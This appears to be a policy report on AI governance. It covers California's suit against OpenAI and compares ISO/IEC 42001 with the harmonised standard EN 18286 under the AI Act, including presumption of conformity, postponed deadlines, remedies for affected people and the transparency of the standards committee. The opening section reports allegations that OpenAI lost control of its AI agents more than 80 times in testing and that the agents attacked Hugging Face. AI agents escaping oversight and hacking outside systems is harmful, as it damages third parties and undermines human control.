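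On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law, which originated in cases about blocked roads and foul smells, lets the state act against conduct that endangers the whole community.

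The complaint's opening allegations are based on OpenAI's own statements and policies, and mention neither a technical standard nor SB 53. The state alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also highlights the accusation that the company obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

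Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This defense could help OpenAI if the company can show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But a whole industry can be careless, and the defense does not address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

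A published standard for testing AI agents safely would have made the dispute simpler. If it had required developers to cut off internet access during dangerous tests and have a person check the agents' activity every hour, the state could ask whether OpenAI had done both. Without such a standard, the state has to persuade the court of what "proper safeguards" would have been. OpenAI might also have welcomed a standard, since it could have cited compliance in its defence.

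Barmann writes that the state wants monetary damages, but according to the complaint's title, it seeks civil penalties, which go to public funds and not to victims, and abatement, an order to remove the danger. Abatement can help people directly. After ten Californian cities and counties sued three former makers of lead paint for public nuisance, the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, much of it to make homes safe. It is less obvious what OpenAI would have to remove, so an order to change how it tests its models seems more likely.

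Hugging Face could bring its own case. Federal and Californian computer-intrusion laws let a system's owner sue for its losses, but the company would have to address intent, since OpenAI did not instruct its agents to attack it. A negligence claim would avoid that problem, and Hugging Face could use OpenAI's own policies as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a speeding police car, California's supreme court accepted that an organisation's safety rules can help a jury decide what due care required. A plaintiff could therefore use a voluntary framework against the company that wrote it, even though nobody outside the company can enforce it directly.

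People further away from the attack have much weaker claims. If an attack like this one took Hugging Face offline for two days, a small translation business in Oakland that uses a model hosted there might lose 3,000 dollars in orders without any damage to its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for income they lost when a leak drove away their customers. The Unfair Competition Law allows the business to sue if it has lost money, but a court can only order OpenAI to change its conduct or return what it took from the business. OpenAI never received the 3,000 dollars, so the business could not recover it under that law.

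## Two quality management standards, one of them with legal effect

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on internal policies that the company allegedly did not follow. That argument would not work against a company that had never written any. Management standards deal with this by requiring companies to write policies, put someone in charge of each, keep records and correct what goes wrong. Together, these arrangements are called a management system.

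ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, is a management standard for any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI. Outside bodies certify companies against it. EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026, is for companies that provide AI systems under the AI Act. The texts overlap so much that the draft of EN 18286 includes an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, but only EN 18286 gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act.

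### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Suppose the software company behind Elena's loan refusal wants a certificate. It first decides which products and offices its management system will cover. Its top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company must assess its AI risks, decide how to handle them, and separately assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also train staff, audit itself and correct the failures it finds.

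An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from or giving outsiders a way to report harm. The company compares its own measures with the list and may leave out a control if it justifies this in writing. For example, it could leave out the reporting channel, arguing that banks deal with borrowers and it does not. An auditor can question that reasoning.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on errors or on differences between groups. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under NIST's framework.

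### What an auditor checks

The auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether people follow the procedures. If they find a serious failure, the company has to correct it before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year.

Auditors work from samples. Suppose a company's procedure requires a bias test before every release, and the company released 20 versions last year. The auditor asks for the records of five. If the company skipped the test once, the auditor has a 25 per cent chance of picking that release. If it skipped the test three times, the auditor has about a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one of those releases.

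When the records are in order, they show that the company ran its test and that a responsible person accepted the result. The auditor does not normally repeat the test. If the company allows a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women and has justified that limit, the standard gives the auditor no number for judging the limit too large.

The certificate therefore applies to the management system, not to any AI system. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits companies from putting the certification mark on a product. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that the certificate does not prove anyone's personal competence, although a sole trader can have a management system certified. Elena's bank can conclude from a certificate that its supplier has a working procedure for finding and correcting problems,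 but not that the scoring system assesses irregular incomes correctly.

The certificate may not cover the scoring system's development. A company with five products can limit the scope to the one whose customers ask for a certificate. Elena can check the scope, because an accredited certifier has to confirm on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. She can also complain to the certifier, which has to consider whether her case shows a weakness in the management system. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, but it cannot require anyone to score her again.

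### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifiers. It covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. Without such rules, a certifier could assign an AI audit to someone who has audited many computer networks but never examined a training dataset.

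Under ISO/IEC 42006, a company still chooses and pays its own certifier, so a strict certifier risks losing customers. The general standard prohibits certifiers from advising the companies they certify, but that removes a different conflict of interest.

An experiment with pollution audits suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired and paid their own auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

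The Gujarat auditors measured emissions against a legal limit, so the researchers could catch a false report by measuring again. An auditor who is too lenient about an AI management system is harder to catch, because the auditor usually has to judge whether a procedure is adequate.

### Whether certified companies perform better

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long studies of its effects, but researchers have examined older certificates for decades. The most encouraging results come from workplace safety. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certifiers' records with US government injury data. They found that certification to OHSAS 18001, a safety management standard, reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent. They found no sign that companies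 had merely become worse at recording injuries.

They also found that the companies seeking certification were already safer than average, so a simple comparison of certified with uncertified companies would overstate the effect of certification. Suppose uncertified companies have 100 injuries a year and similar companies about to seek certification have 80. If certification then reduces the 80 by a fifth, to 64, certified companies have 36 fewer injuries than uncertified ones, but certification accounts for only 16 of the 36.

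Results for the environmental standard ISO 14001 are more mixed. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the standard improved compliance with government regulations. *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (Barla, 2007) followed 37 paper mills and found that certification did not reduce their discharges of suspended solids or the amount of waste water, although one measure of organic pollution improved.

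*Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 94 studies, most of which reported benefits. However, many of these studies asked managers to rate their own company's performance, and managers who have just paid for a certificate have a reason to rate it favourably.

Some companies do only document more. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 outperformed uncertified ones if they used the standard in their daily work, but not if they applied it poorly. Both groups held the same certificate, so customers could not use it to tell which facilities applied the standard well.

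A certificate may also improve a company's business results without doing much for other people. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001, the general quality standard, survived more often and grew faster than similar companies, but the total cost of their workers' injuries did not fall.

These studies make it plausible that ISO/IEC 42001 could reduce harm where managers take it seriously. But the safety researchers were able to measure an effect because US employers have to record injuries. Lenders keep no comparable record of the creditworthy people they refused, so a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be much harder.

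### Why the Commission wanted a different standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the Act became law, and adopting it would have saved years of drafting. But the European Commission requested a new standard because the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match what the Act requires.

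The definition of risk matters most. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, and an organisation usually judges it against its own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's research centre, describes "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and dealing with risks to individuals.

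The two ideas of risk can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the scoring system at Elena's bank wrongly refuses 300 creditworthy applicants a year. The bank loses 400 euros of profit on each, or 120,000 euros in total. Each applicant borrows elsewhere and pays 1,500 euros more in interest, or 450,000 euros in total. Correcting the error would cost 200,000 euros. A bank that considers only its own objectives would leave the error in place, but one that counts the harm to applicants would correct it.

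This comparison is slightly unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, because its impact assessment would alert the bank to the 450,000 euros. The standard requires an organisation to examine harm to people and take the results into account, but only the Act makes preventing that harm the purpose of the whole management system.

Another obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations leave out controls. Smith, a standards specialist, explains that a standard supporting the Act must not let the provider make arbitrary choices, such as picking from a list of controls. The JRC also wanted the new standard to focus on products, since international standards tend to focus on the organisation. But it accepted that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were useful, and EN 18286 reuses several of them.

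| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk AI systems |
| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty | Probability and severity of harm |
| Discretion | May leave out listed controls and give reasons | May choose the method, but has to show that it meets every applicable legal requirement |
| Usual check | Outside certifier | The provider itself, for most high-risk systems |
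| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | Yes, within limits |

European buyers could easily confuse the two. In early 2026, CEN and CENELEC held an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard as well. ETUC stressed that this version was not intended to be harmonised under the AI Act. Buyers who see "EN" before the number may still assume that a certificate proves compliance with European law.

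### Two votes on EN 18286

The national standards bodies did not approve the first version of EN 18286. When the public enquiry closed in January 2026, too few national members supported the draft, and it also missed the population-weighted threshold, according to ETUC. The project editor proposed an answer to each of the enquiry's 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider them.

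iTeh Standards lists 11 June as the date on which the second vote closed. This time the standard passed, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal.

The failed vote shows that national bodies can stop a draft that they consider inadequate. It cost EN 18286 less than five months.

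CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything." The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. Under the draft, a provider has to identify the legal requirements for each system and decide how to meet them. It may use harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. If it uses another standard or its own solution, it has to justify the choice and keep objective evidence that it meets each requirement.

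Some of the draft's requirements could help people like Elena. A provider that finds a fault in one system must consider whether similar faults exist elsewhere. It must also review its quality management system if an investigation of a serious incident shows that the system was inadequate. The regular reviews must consider interested parties, "particularly affected persons".

Other passages are only recommendations. The draft counts a claim that an AI system has caused harm as a complaint, so a letter from Elena would qualify, but only recommends that managers consider complaints in their reviews. It also recommends consulting affected people before design begins, or human rights organisations where direct consultation is impossible. These recommendations are in an informative annex, so a provider can ignore them and still conform to the standard.

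The provider writes its documentation for auditors and keeps it ready for the authorities. The standard gives Elena no right to see this documentation. The Greek standards body put the full enquiry draft of the standard online, so she could have read it, but the final version is for sale.

Comments from the enquiry may have changed any of these clauses. Changes are visible in the final scope, which now says the standard is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems and no longer mentions improving the quality management system, only defining, implementing and maintaining it.

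### What the presumption covers

Every harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to the law. In the enquiry draft, this annex covered nearly all of Article 17(1), which lists the parts of a quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data management, reporting serious incidents and keeping records. It also covered Article 72, on monitoring AI systems after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before they sell a system.

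It marked Article 17(2) as "Not covered". That paragraph lets providers adapt the quality management system to their size. A firm with six employees may therefore simplify its procedures, but it cannot rely on the presumption of conformity to show that the simpler version is good enough.

Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system required by Article 9. The annex also made the presumption for this part conditional on the provider's risk management complying with Article 9, which a provider cannot establish by following EN 18286 alone.

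More importantly for Elena, the annex did not list Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. They cover risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. JTC 21 is writing separate standards for these requirements. A software company can therefore have the presumption for its testing procedure but not for the accuracy of its scoring system.

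The legal basis is also in some doubt. In a recital to its revised request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which do not include Article 17. Authorities will probably respect the presumption anyway, because the Commission requested a standard for Article 17 and then cited that standard, but a court that read the original wording strictly might not.

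Although EN 18286 has legal effect, in most cases no outsider has to check whether a company follows it. For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies, called notified bodies, are mainly involved when the system identifies people biometrically. A provider can choose to hire a certifier, and iTeh Standards already advertises several next to its entry for EN 18286. ISO/IEC 42001 usually does involve an outside auditor, but it has no legal effect.

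### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The condition about Article 9 makes prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, especially important. According to ETUC, it sets requirements for identifying, assessing and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. It explicitly considers vulnerable people and describes how a provider can determine whether its measures reduce risks to an acceptable level.

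The draft leaves that level to the provider, which defines its own criteria and then compares the remaining risk with them. The definition of severity in EN 18286, taken from prEN 18228, gives some guidance. For fundamental rights, the provider has to consider how many people a harm affects, whether it is reversible, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. A note adds that severity does not have to be a number.

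Suppose two companies sell credit scoring systems to banks. One accepts a risk that data errors lead to the refusal of 1 in 100 creditworthy applicants, because those refused can apply elsewhere. The other accepts only 1 in 1,000. If the banks together receive 50,000 applications a year from creditworthy people, data errors could lead to 500 refusals a year under the first company's limit and 50 under the second's. Both companies could follow the draft, provided they justify their criteria.

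Article 9 of the AI Act requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and doesn't set the criteria for that judgment. Medical device manufacturers also set their own criteria under ISO 14971, their industry's risk management standard. But for most devices that carry more than a low risk, a notified body examines the documentation and can object if the criteria are too generous. A credit-scoring company judges its own criteria unless an authority investigates.

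The JRC expected the European standards to do more than set out a procedure. It accepted that they could not prescribe a measure for every system, but wanted clear requirements on outcomes and evidence from tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. Requiring providers to consult affected people on the criteria for acceptable risk would be a useful compromise. The draft of EN 18286 mentions that providers could consult on these criteria, but again only in its informative annex.

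### How late standards postponed the law

The rules for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. In 2024, the JRC wrote that standards had to be ready "well before August 2026" to give providers time to prepare. It attributed the delays partly to disagreements in the committees about which standards to write and what to cover. By early summer 2026, no harmonised standard for the Act was available.

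The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council of the EU did so on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. That was six days before the rules were originally due to apply.

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
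|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had first proposed that the rules apply once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. This was sensible, because the original proposal would have let slow committees delay the rules, and companies that benefit from a delay send experts to those committees.

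Supporters of the postponement had a reasonable case. Without standards, every provider would have had to interpret general terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" itself, and small companies can least afford the lawyers needed to do this. Some providers would have spent money on procedures that a later standard made obsolete.

But the requirements could legally apply without the standards. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 itself explains that the Act's essential requirements allow an assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Legislators could have let the rules start on time and told authorities to be lenient at first with providers that had made a serious effort. Elena could then have relied on the Act from August 2026. Instead, legislators delayed her protection by 16 months because the voluntary standards were missing.

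For some people the delay will be much longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If the software company sells its system to Elena's bank in November 2027 and never substantially redesigns it, the high-risk requirements may still not apply when the bank refuses someone in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, but a private bank's system does not. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to sell systems that qualify for this exemption.

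Since October 2026, providers have been able to use EN 18286 to gain a presumption that they meet a duty, even though that duty does not apply until December 2027. The early start gives them time to set up their procedures, which was the purpose of having standards first.

### Complaints and representative actions

Suppose it is 2028, the software company follows EN 18286, and its system still reads Elena's income as 400 euros too low. What can she do under the AI Act?

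The Act offers individuals less than the GDPR does because it follows a different model. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the Act is inspired by product safety law. In that field, authorities check manufacturers and remove dangerous products from the market, and individuals mainly provide them with information.

Apart from her right to an explanation under Article 86, Elena's most direct option is to complain under Article 85. Anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. For a system used by a bank, that authority will usually be the national financial supervisor. Elena doesn't need a lawyer or a contract with the software company to complain.

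As with a complaint to the AI Office, she is not entitled to a decision on her case. The GDPR is stronger because it lets a person take a data protection authority to court if the authority does not handle a complaint, or does not inform the person about its progress within three months.

Unlike Elena, the authority can demand the technical documentation, examine the training data and, under stricter conditions, inspect the source code. It can also order the company to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. A provider without an adequate quality management system risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but Elena would receive none of that money.

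A representative action lets an approved organisation, typically a consumer association, sue on behalf of many consumers. The AI Act amended the EU's 2020 directive on such actions so that it also covers the Act. This suits Elena's case, since the same error affects 300 applicants a year at her bank. Few of them would hire a lawyer over 1,500 euros in extra interest, but together they lose 450,000 euros.

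The association can ask a court to stop the infringement. To get this order, it does not have to prove that individual consumers lost money or that the company was careless. If it presents the evidence it can reasonably obtain, the court can also order the company to disclose more, which might include the thresholds and test results that Elena could not find in any published standard.

Compensation is harder to obtain, because the directive lets an association seek it only where EU or national law provides for it, and the AI Act contains no claim for damages. An association would have to rely on other law, such as national rules that make companies liable for breaking a law meant to protect individuals. Courts have yet to decide whether the Act's requirements for providers count as such a law. In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to link a breach of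 the Act to the resulting harm, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's rules on defective products do not cover the purely financial loss from a refused loan.

The directive also covers only consumers. A borrower who wants to buy a car for private use qualifies. A job applicant rejected by hiring software probably does not, because she is not acting as a consumer when she looks for work. She can still complain to the authority or sue under equality law.

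### Does the presumption help or hinder Elena?

The effect depends on what she complains about.

| Elena's complaint | Main rule | Effect of following EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| The system misreads irregular incomes | Accuracy (Article 15) | No presumption |
| The training data include too few people on short contracts | Data quality (Article 10) | No presumption |
| The company's testing procedure is inadequate | Quality management (Article 17) | The authority has to show that the procedure does not meet the Act |
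| The company did not follow its testing procedure | Quality management (Article 17) | The company has departed from the standard and cannot rely on the presumption for this point |
| The system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights | Compliant systems that present a risk (Article 82) | The authority can order measures anyway |

Her strongest complaint is that the system got her income wrong, and EN 18286 gives the company no presumption on that point. The standard could still influence the authority. A supervisor with a small staff and 500 complaints may start with companies that follow no standard at all. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it means a company can benefit from the standard even in areas the standard does not cover.

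The presumption is an obstacle if Elena wants to argue that the procedure itself was too weak. Suppose the company tests each new version on 1,000 past applications, only 20 of them from people on short contracts. If EN 18286 allows this, an authority that thinks 20 are too few has to explain why the Act requires more. Elena cannot easily supply that argument because she does not know how the company tests its system.

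EN 18286 can also help her. A company that claims to follow it has to keep written evidence, so an authority investigating her complaint knows which records to ask for. If the company's procedure requires a review after 10 similar complaints and it received 60 without doing anything, the authority can prove the failure from the company's own files. Under Article 17 alone, the company might have argued that it didn't need a procedure in that form.

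Her claims under equality law and the GDPR are unchanged. The enquiry draft includes a warning that other EU legislation may apply to the same products.

So for now the presumption does Elena little harm. That will change if the Commission cites the standards on risk management, data, bias and accuracy. The company could then claim a presumption on the points where her arguments are strongest, including the level of risk it chose to accept. The Commission could reduce that danger when it reviews prEN 18228, by refusing to cite it unless providers have to publish their criteria for acceptable risk. Elena, or a consumer association acting for her, could then at least show the authority that the company had planned for 500 wrong refusals a year when a competitor allowed only 50.

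## The complaint about who writes the European AI standards and who may read them

The experts in JTC 21 drafted the clause in prEN 18228 that lets a provider set its own limit on acceptable risk. The public cannot look up who those experts are or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman.

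### From a campaign report to the Ombudsman's decision

The group put its questions to the European Commission before publishing a report on the committee in January 2025. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) confirmed that minutes and a list of participants exist, but said that only participants can read them, citing data protection and copyright. The Commission also wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" the standards bodies produce, or for how they produce it.

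In May 2025, the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The group had already complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

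The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the Commission's denial of responsibility "difficult to reconcile with recent case law". She asked 13 questions and demanded to inspect several documents, including a list of members with their employers.

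In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission described its role as "central" and accepted a duty to monitor the standards bodies in detail. It still maintained that those bodies were responsible for the technical content. The inquiry had therefore changed how the Commission described its duties, but not its position on the documents.

Anjinho was only partly satisfied. In April she wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include more groups. She then asked for a meeting about transparency, particularly whether the Commission has legal means to demand more.

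She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She noted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, carries out a meaningful review of their standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. However, she suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which mentions the request but not the finding of no maladministration.

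Both sides can find some support in this outcome, but it has limits. The Ombudsman examines how EU institutions behave. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, and she cannot order the Commission to follow her suggestions. A finding that the Commission did its job also does not establish that the committee is balanced.

### Two counts of the same committee

The campaigners and the Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21, and both have figures.

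| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| People covered | 143 participants the group had identified | Experts in the working groups who answered |
| Consultants | Counted with companies | Possibly counted as "independents" |
| Result | 55% companies or consultancies, 16% academia, 9% civil society | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents |

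The campaigners' count is incomplete. They counted 143 experts, of whom 55 per cent, or about 79, worked for companies or consultancies. In January 2025 the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the campaigners had missed at least 57. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the business share would be between about 40 per cent, if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent, if all of them did.

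The questionnaire has a similar weakness, because it counts only those who chose to answer. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many did. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and the platform's membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

The category of "independents" may explain much of the disagreement. A freelance consultant who advises software companies could honestly tick that box, while the campaigners would count the same person as business. If just eight of the 79 people they counted as business ticked it, the business share would fall to 71 out of 143, slightly under half, and both counts could be accurate. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had still accepted that industry made up the majority.

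Even a perfect count of members would not show who has influence. The experts draft by consensus, but the national bodies cast the votes. A company may pay someone to attend every meeting and prepare text in the evenings, while a charity's expert joins when other work allows, yet each counts as one member. Leadership positions also matter, and the campaigners' account of these needs some correction. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, chairs Working Group 2. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly follows the work.

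The complaint about Microsoft is weaker. The campaigners asked whether it was a conflict of interest for the company to host a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission answered that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Providing a free meeting room is poor evidence that a company controlled the text of a standard. Better evidence would show who proposed a clause, who opposed it and whether it stayed in the text. Much of that would be in the minutes and working documents.

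### What the participants may not disclose

CEN and CENELEC's internal rules state that working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in the work. Under a separate code of conduct, participants may use what they hear in meetings, but they need consent to reveal who said it or whom that person works for, unless the remark is in the official minutes.

There are reasonable grounds for this confidentiality. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a proposed test is unworkable if the remark will not appear in the press the next day. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, and the members of both organisations earn money from selling the finished text. Publishing minutes that quote long passages of a draft could reduce those sales.

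Neither reason applies to a list of names and employers. It would contain nothing anyone could sell and would not show who took which position. Data protection law does matter here, but a committee could make disclosure of these details a condition of membership and tell experts so when they join.

The Commission also objected that the rules for its own expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems from JTC 21. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but the campaigners' main request was for disclosure. A committee can let a software company's employee take part and still publish the company's name. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

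The Commission's reply to the request for minutes also depends on a fine distinction between having access to documents and holding them. Five officials from one of its AI units have access to the JTC 21 folders on the internal platform, but the Commission said it held none of the documents requested. The EU's regulation on public access to documents covers those that an institution holds, so the Commission can follow the committee's work closely without holding papers that a citizen could request.

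CEN and CENELEC have done more to open up their AI work than they usually do. JTC 21 has a public website, and the ETUC newsletter has about 500 subscribers. Anyone may also ask to join the work through a national standards body. Elena could do this, but it would take months of her time to learn who wrote the rules on credit scoring.

### The cost of taking part and the need for experts

EU law recognises four organisations that represent weaker interests in standardisation, and the Commission pays them yearly grants. The grants average 1.65 million euros for SBS, 1.37 million for ANEC, 833,000 for ECOS and 366,000 for ETUC, or about 4.2 million in total.

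These sums cover all standardisation, from toys to building materials, not just AI. If one specialist costs 100,000 euros a year, including travel, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people to represent European workers on every committee that concerns them. The largest grant goes to small businesses, some of which sell AI systems themselves. Only ANEC's work is clearly for borrowers like Elena.

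The Commission cites its own evaluation of the system, which found that EU money covers most of the costs these organisations face. It also found that they struggle with the length of the procedures, a shortage of skills and the way the standards bodies make decisions. They still have difficulty contributing to international standards, some of which JTC 21 adopts. Further grants help individual experts and organisations take part. Several groups with knowledge of fundamental rights do so, including Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children.

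The Commission defends the strong presence of industry by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical one takes specialists, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. The need for specialists is hard to dispute, because someone has to know whether a robustness test is feasible for a model with billions of parameters, and most people with that knowledge work for companies. A committee without them could produce a standard that nobody can follow.

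But an engineer's knowledge does not answer every question in these standards. An engineer can establish that data errors will cause 500 wrong refusals a year and that a better check would reduce them to 50, but not whether 500 is acceptable. The 450 people whom the better check would save from a wrong refusal have at least as much to contribute to that question as an engineer does, and the company that would pay for the check has an interest in the answer.

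### Free to read after citation, but not before

The European standards bodies other than ETSI generally sell their texts through their national members. The cybersecurity draft costs about 150 euros in Germany. At that price, an association that wanted to comment on five drafts might pay around 750 euros, unless a national body put them online, as the Greek one did with EN 18286.

A dispute over standards for toys changed who may read finished standards. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys such as chemistry sets. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal.

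On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). It accepted that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of the legal effects that legislation gives them. The rule of law requires free access to the law, and people may need a standard to check whether a product complies. The Court therefore found that the public interest in disclosure overrode the commercial interests.

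The ruling helps Elena with EN 18286. The Commission reads it as an obligation to disclose any standard that forms part of EU law, and says a standard becomes part of EU law when it is cited in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was cited there in October 2026. The standards bodies sell the text, but Elena can request it from the Commission under the regulation on access to documents. She does not have to give a reason, electronic access is free, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. Copyright still applies, so a consumer association that got the text this way could not simply post it on its website.

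In the Commission's view, she has no such claim to a draft. A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so a draft is not part of EU law and the ruling does not apply. The Commission concludes that it must refuse access to drafts, minutes, agendas and experts' contributions to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. CEN reports that the Commission itself has permanent access to the drafts.

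The first part of this argument is sound, because the Court did base its ruling on legal effects. But the conclusion goes further than the judgment. As Anjinho pointed out in April, the Court took no position on whether an overriding public interest could also justify releasing documents about how a standard was developed. The Commission treats this question as if the Court had answered no.

As a result, Elena may have to pay to read a standard while her comments could still affect it, but can read it free of charge once it is hard to change. By contrast, the access regulation provides for wider access to documents when EU institutions act as legislators, so that citizens can follow a law before it is final.

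The ruling may also explain why the Commission has received no standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. ISO and IEC depend partly on sales, and anyone can now ask for the text of a cited standard.

### The proposal to replace the standardisation regulation

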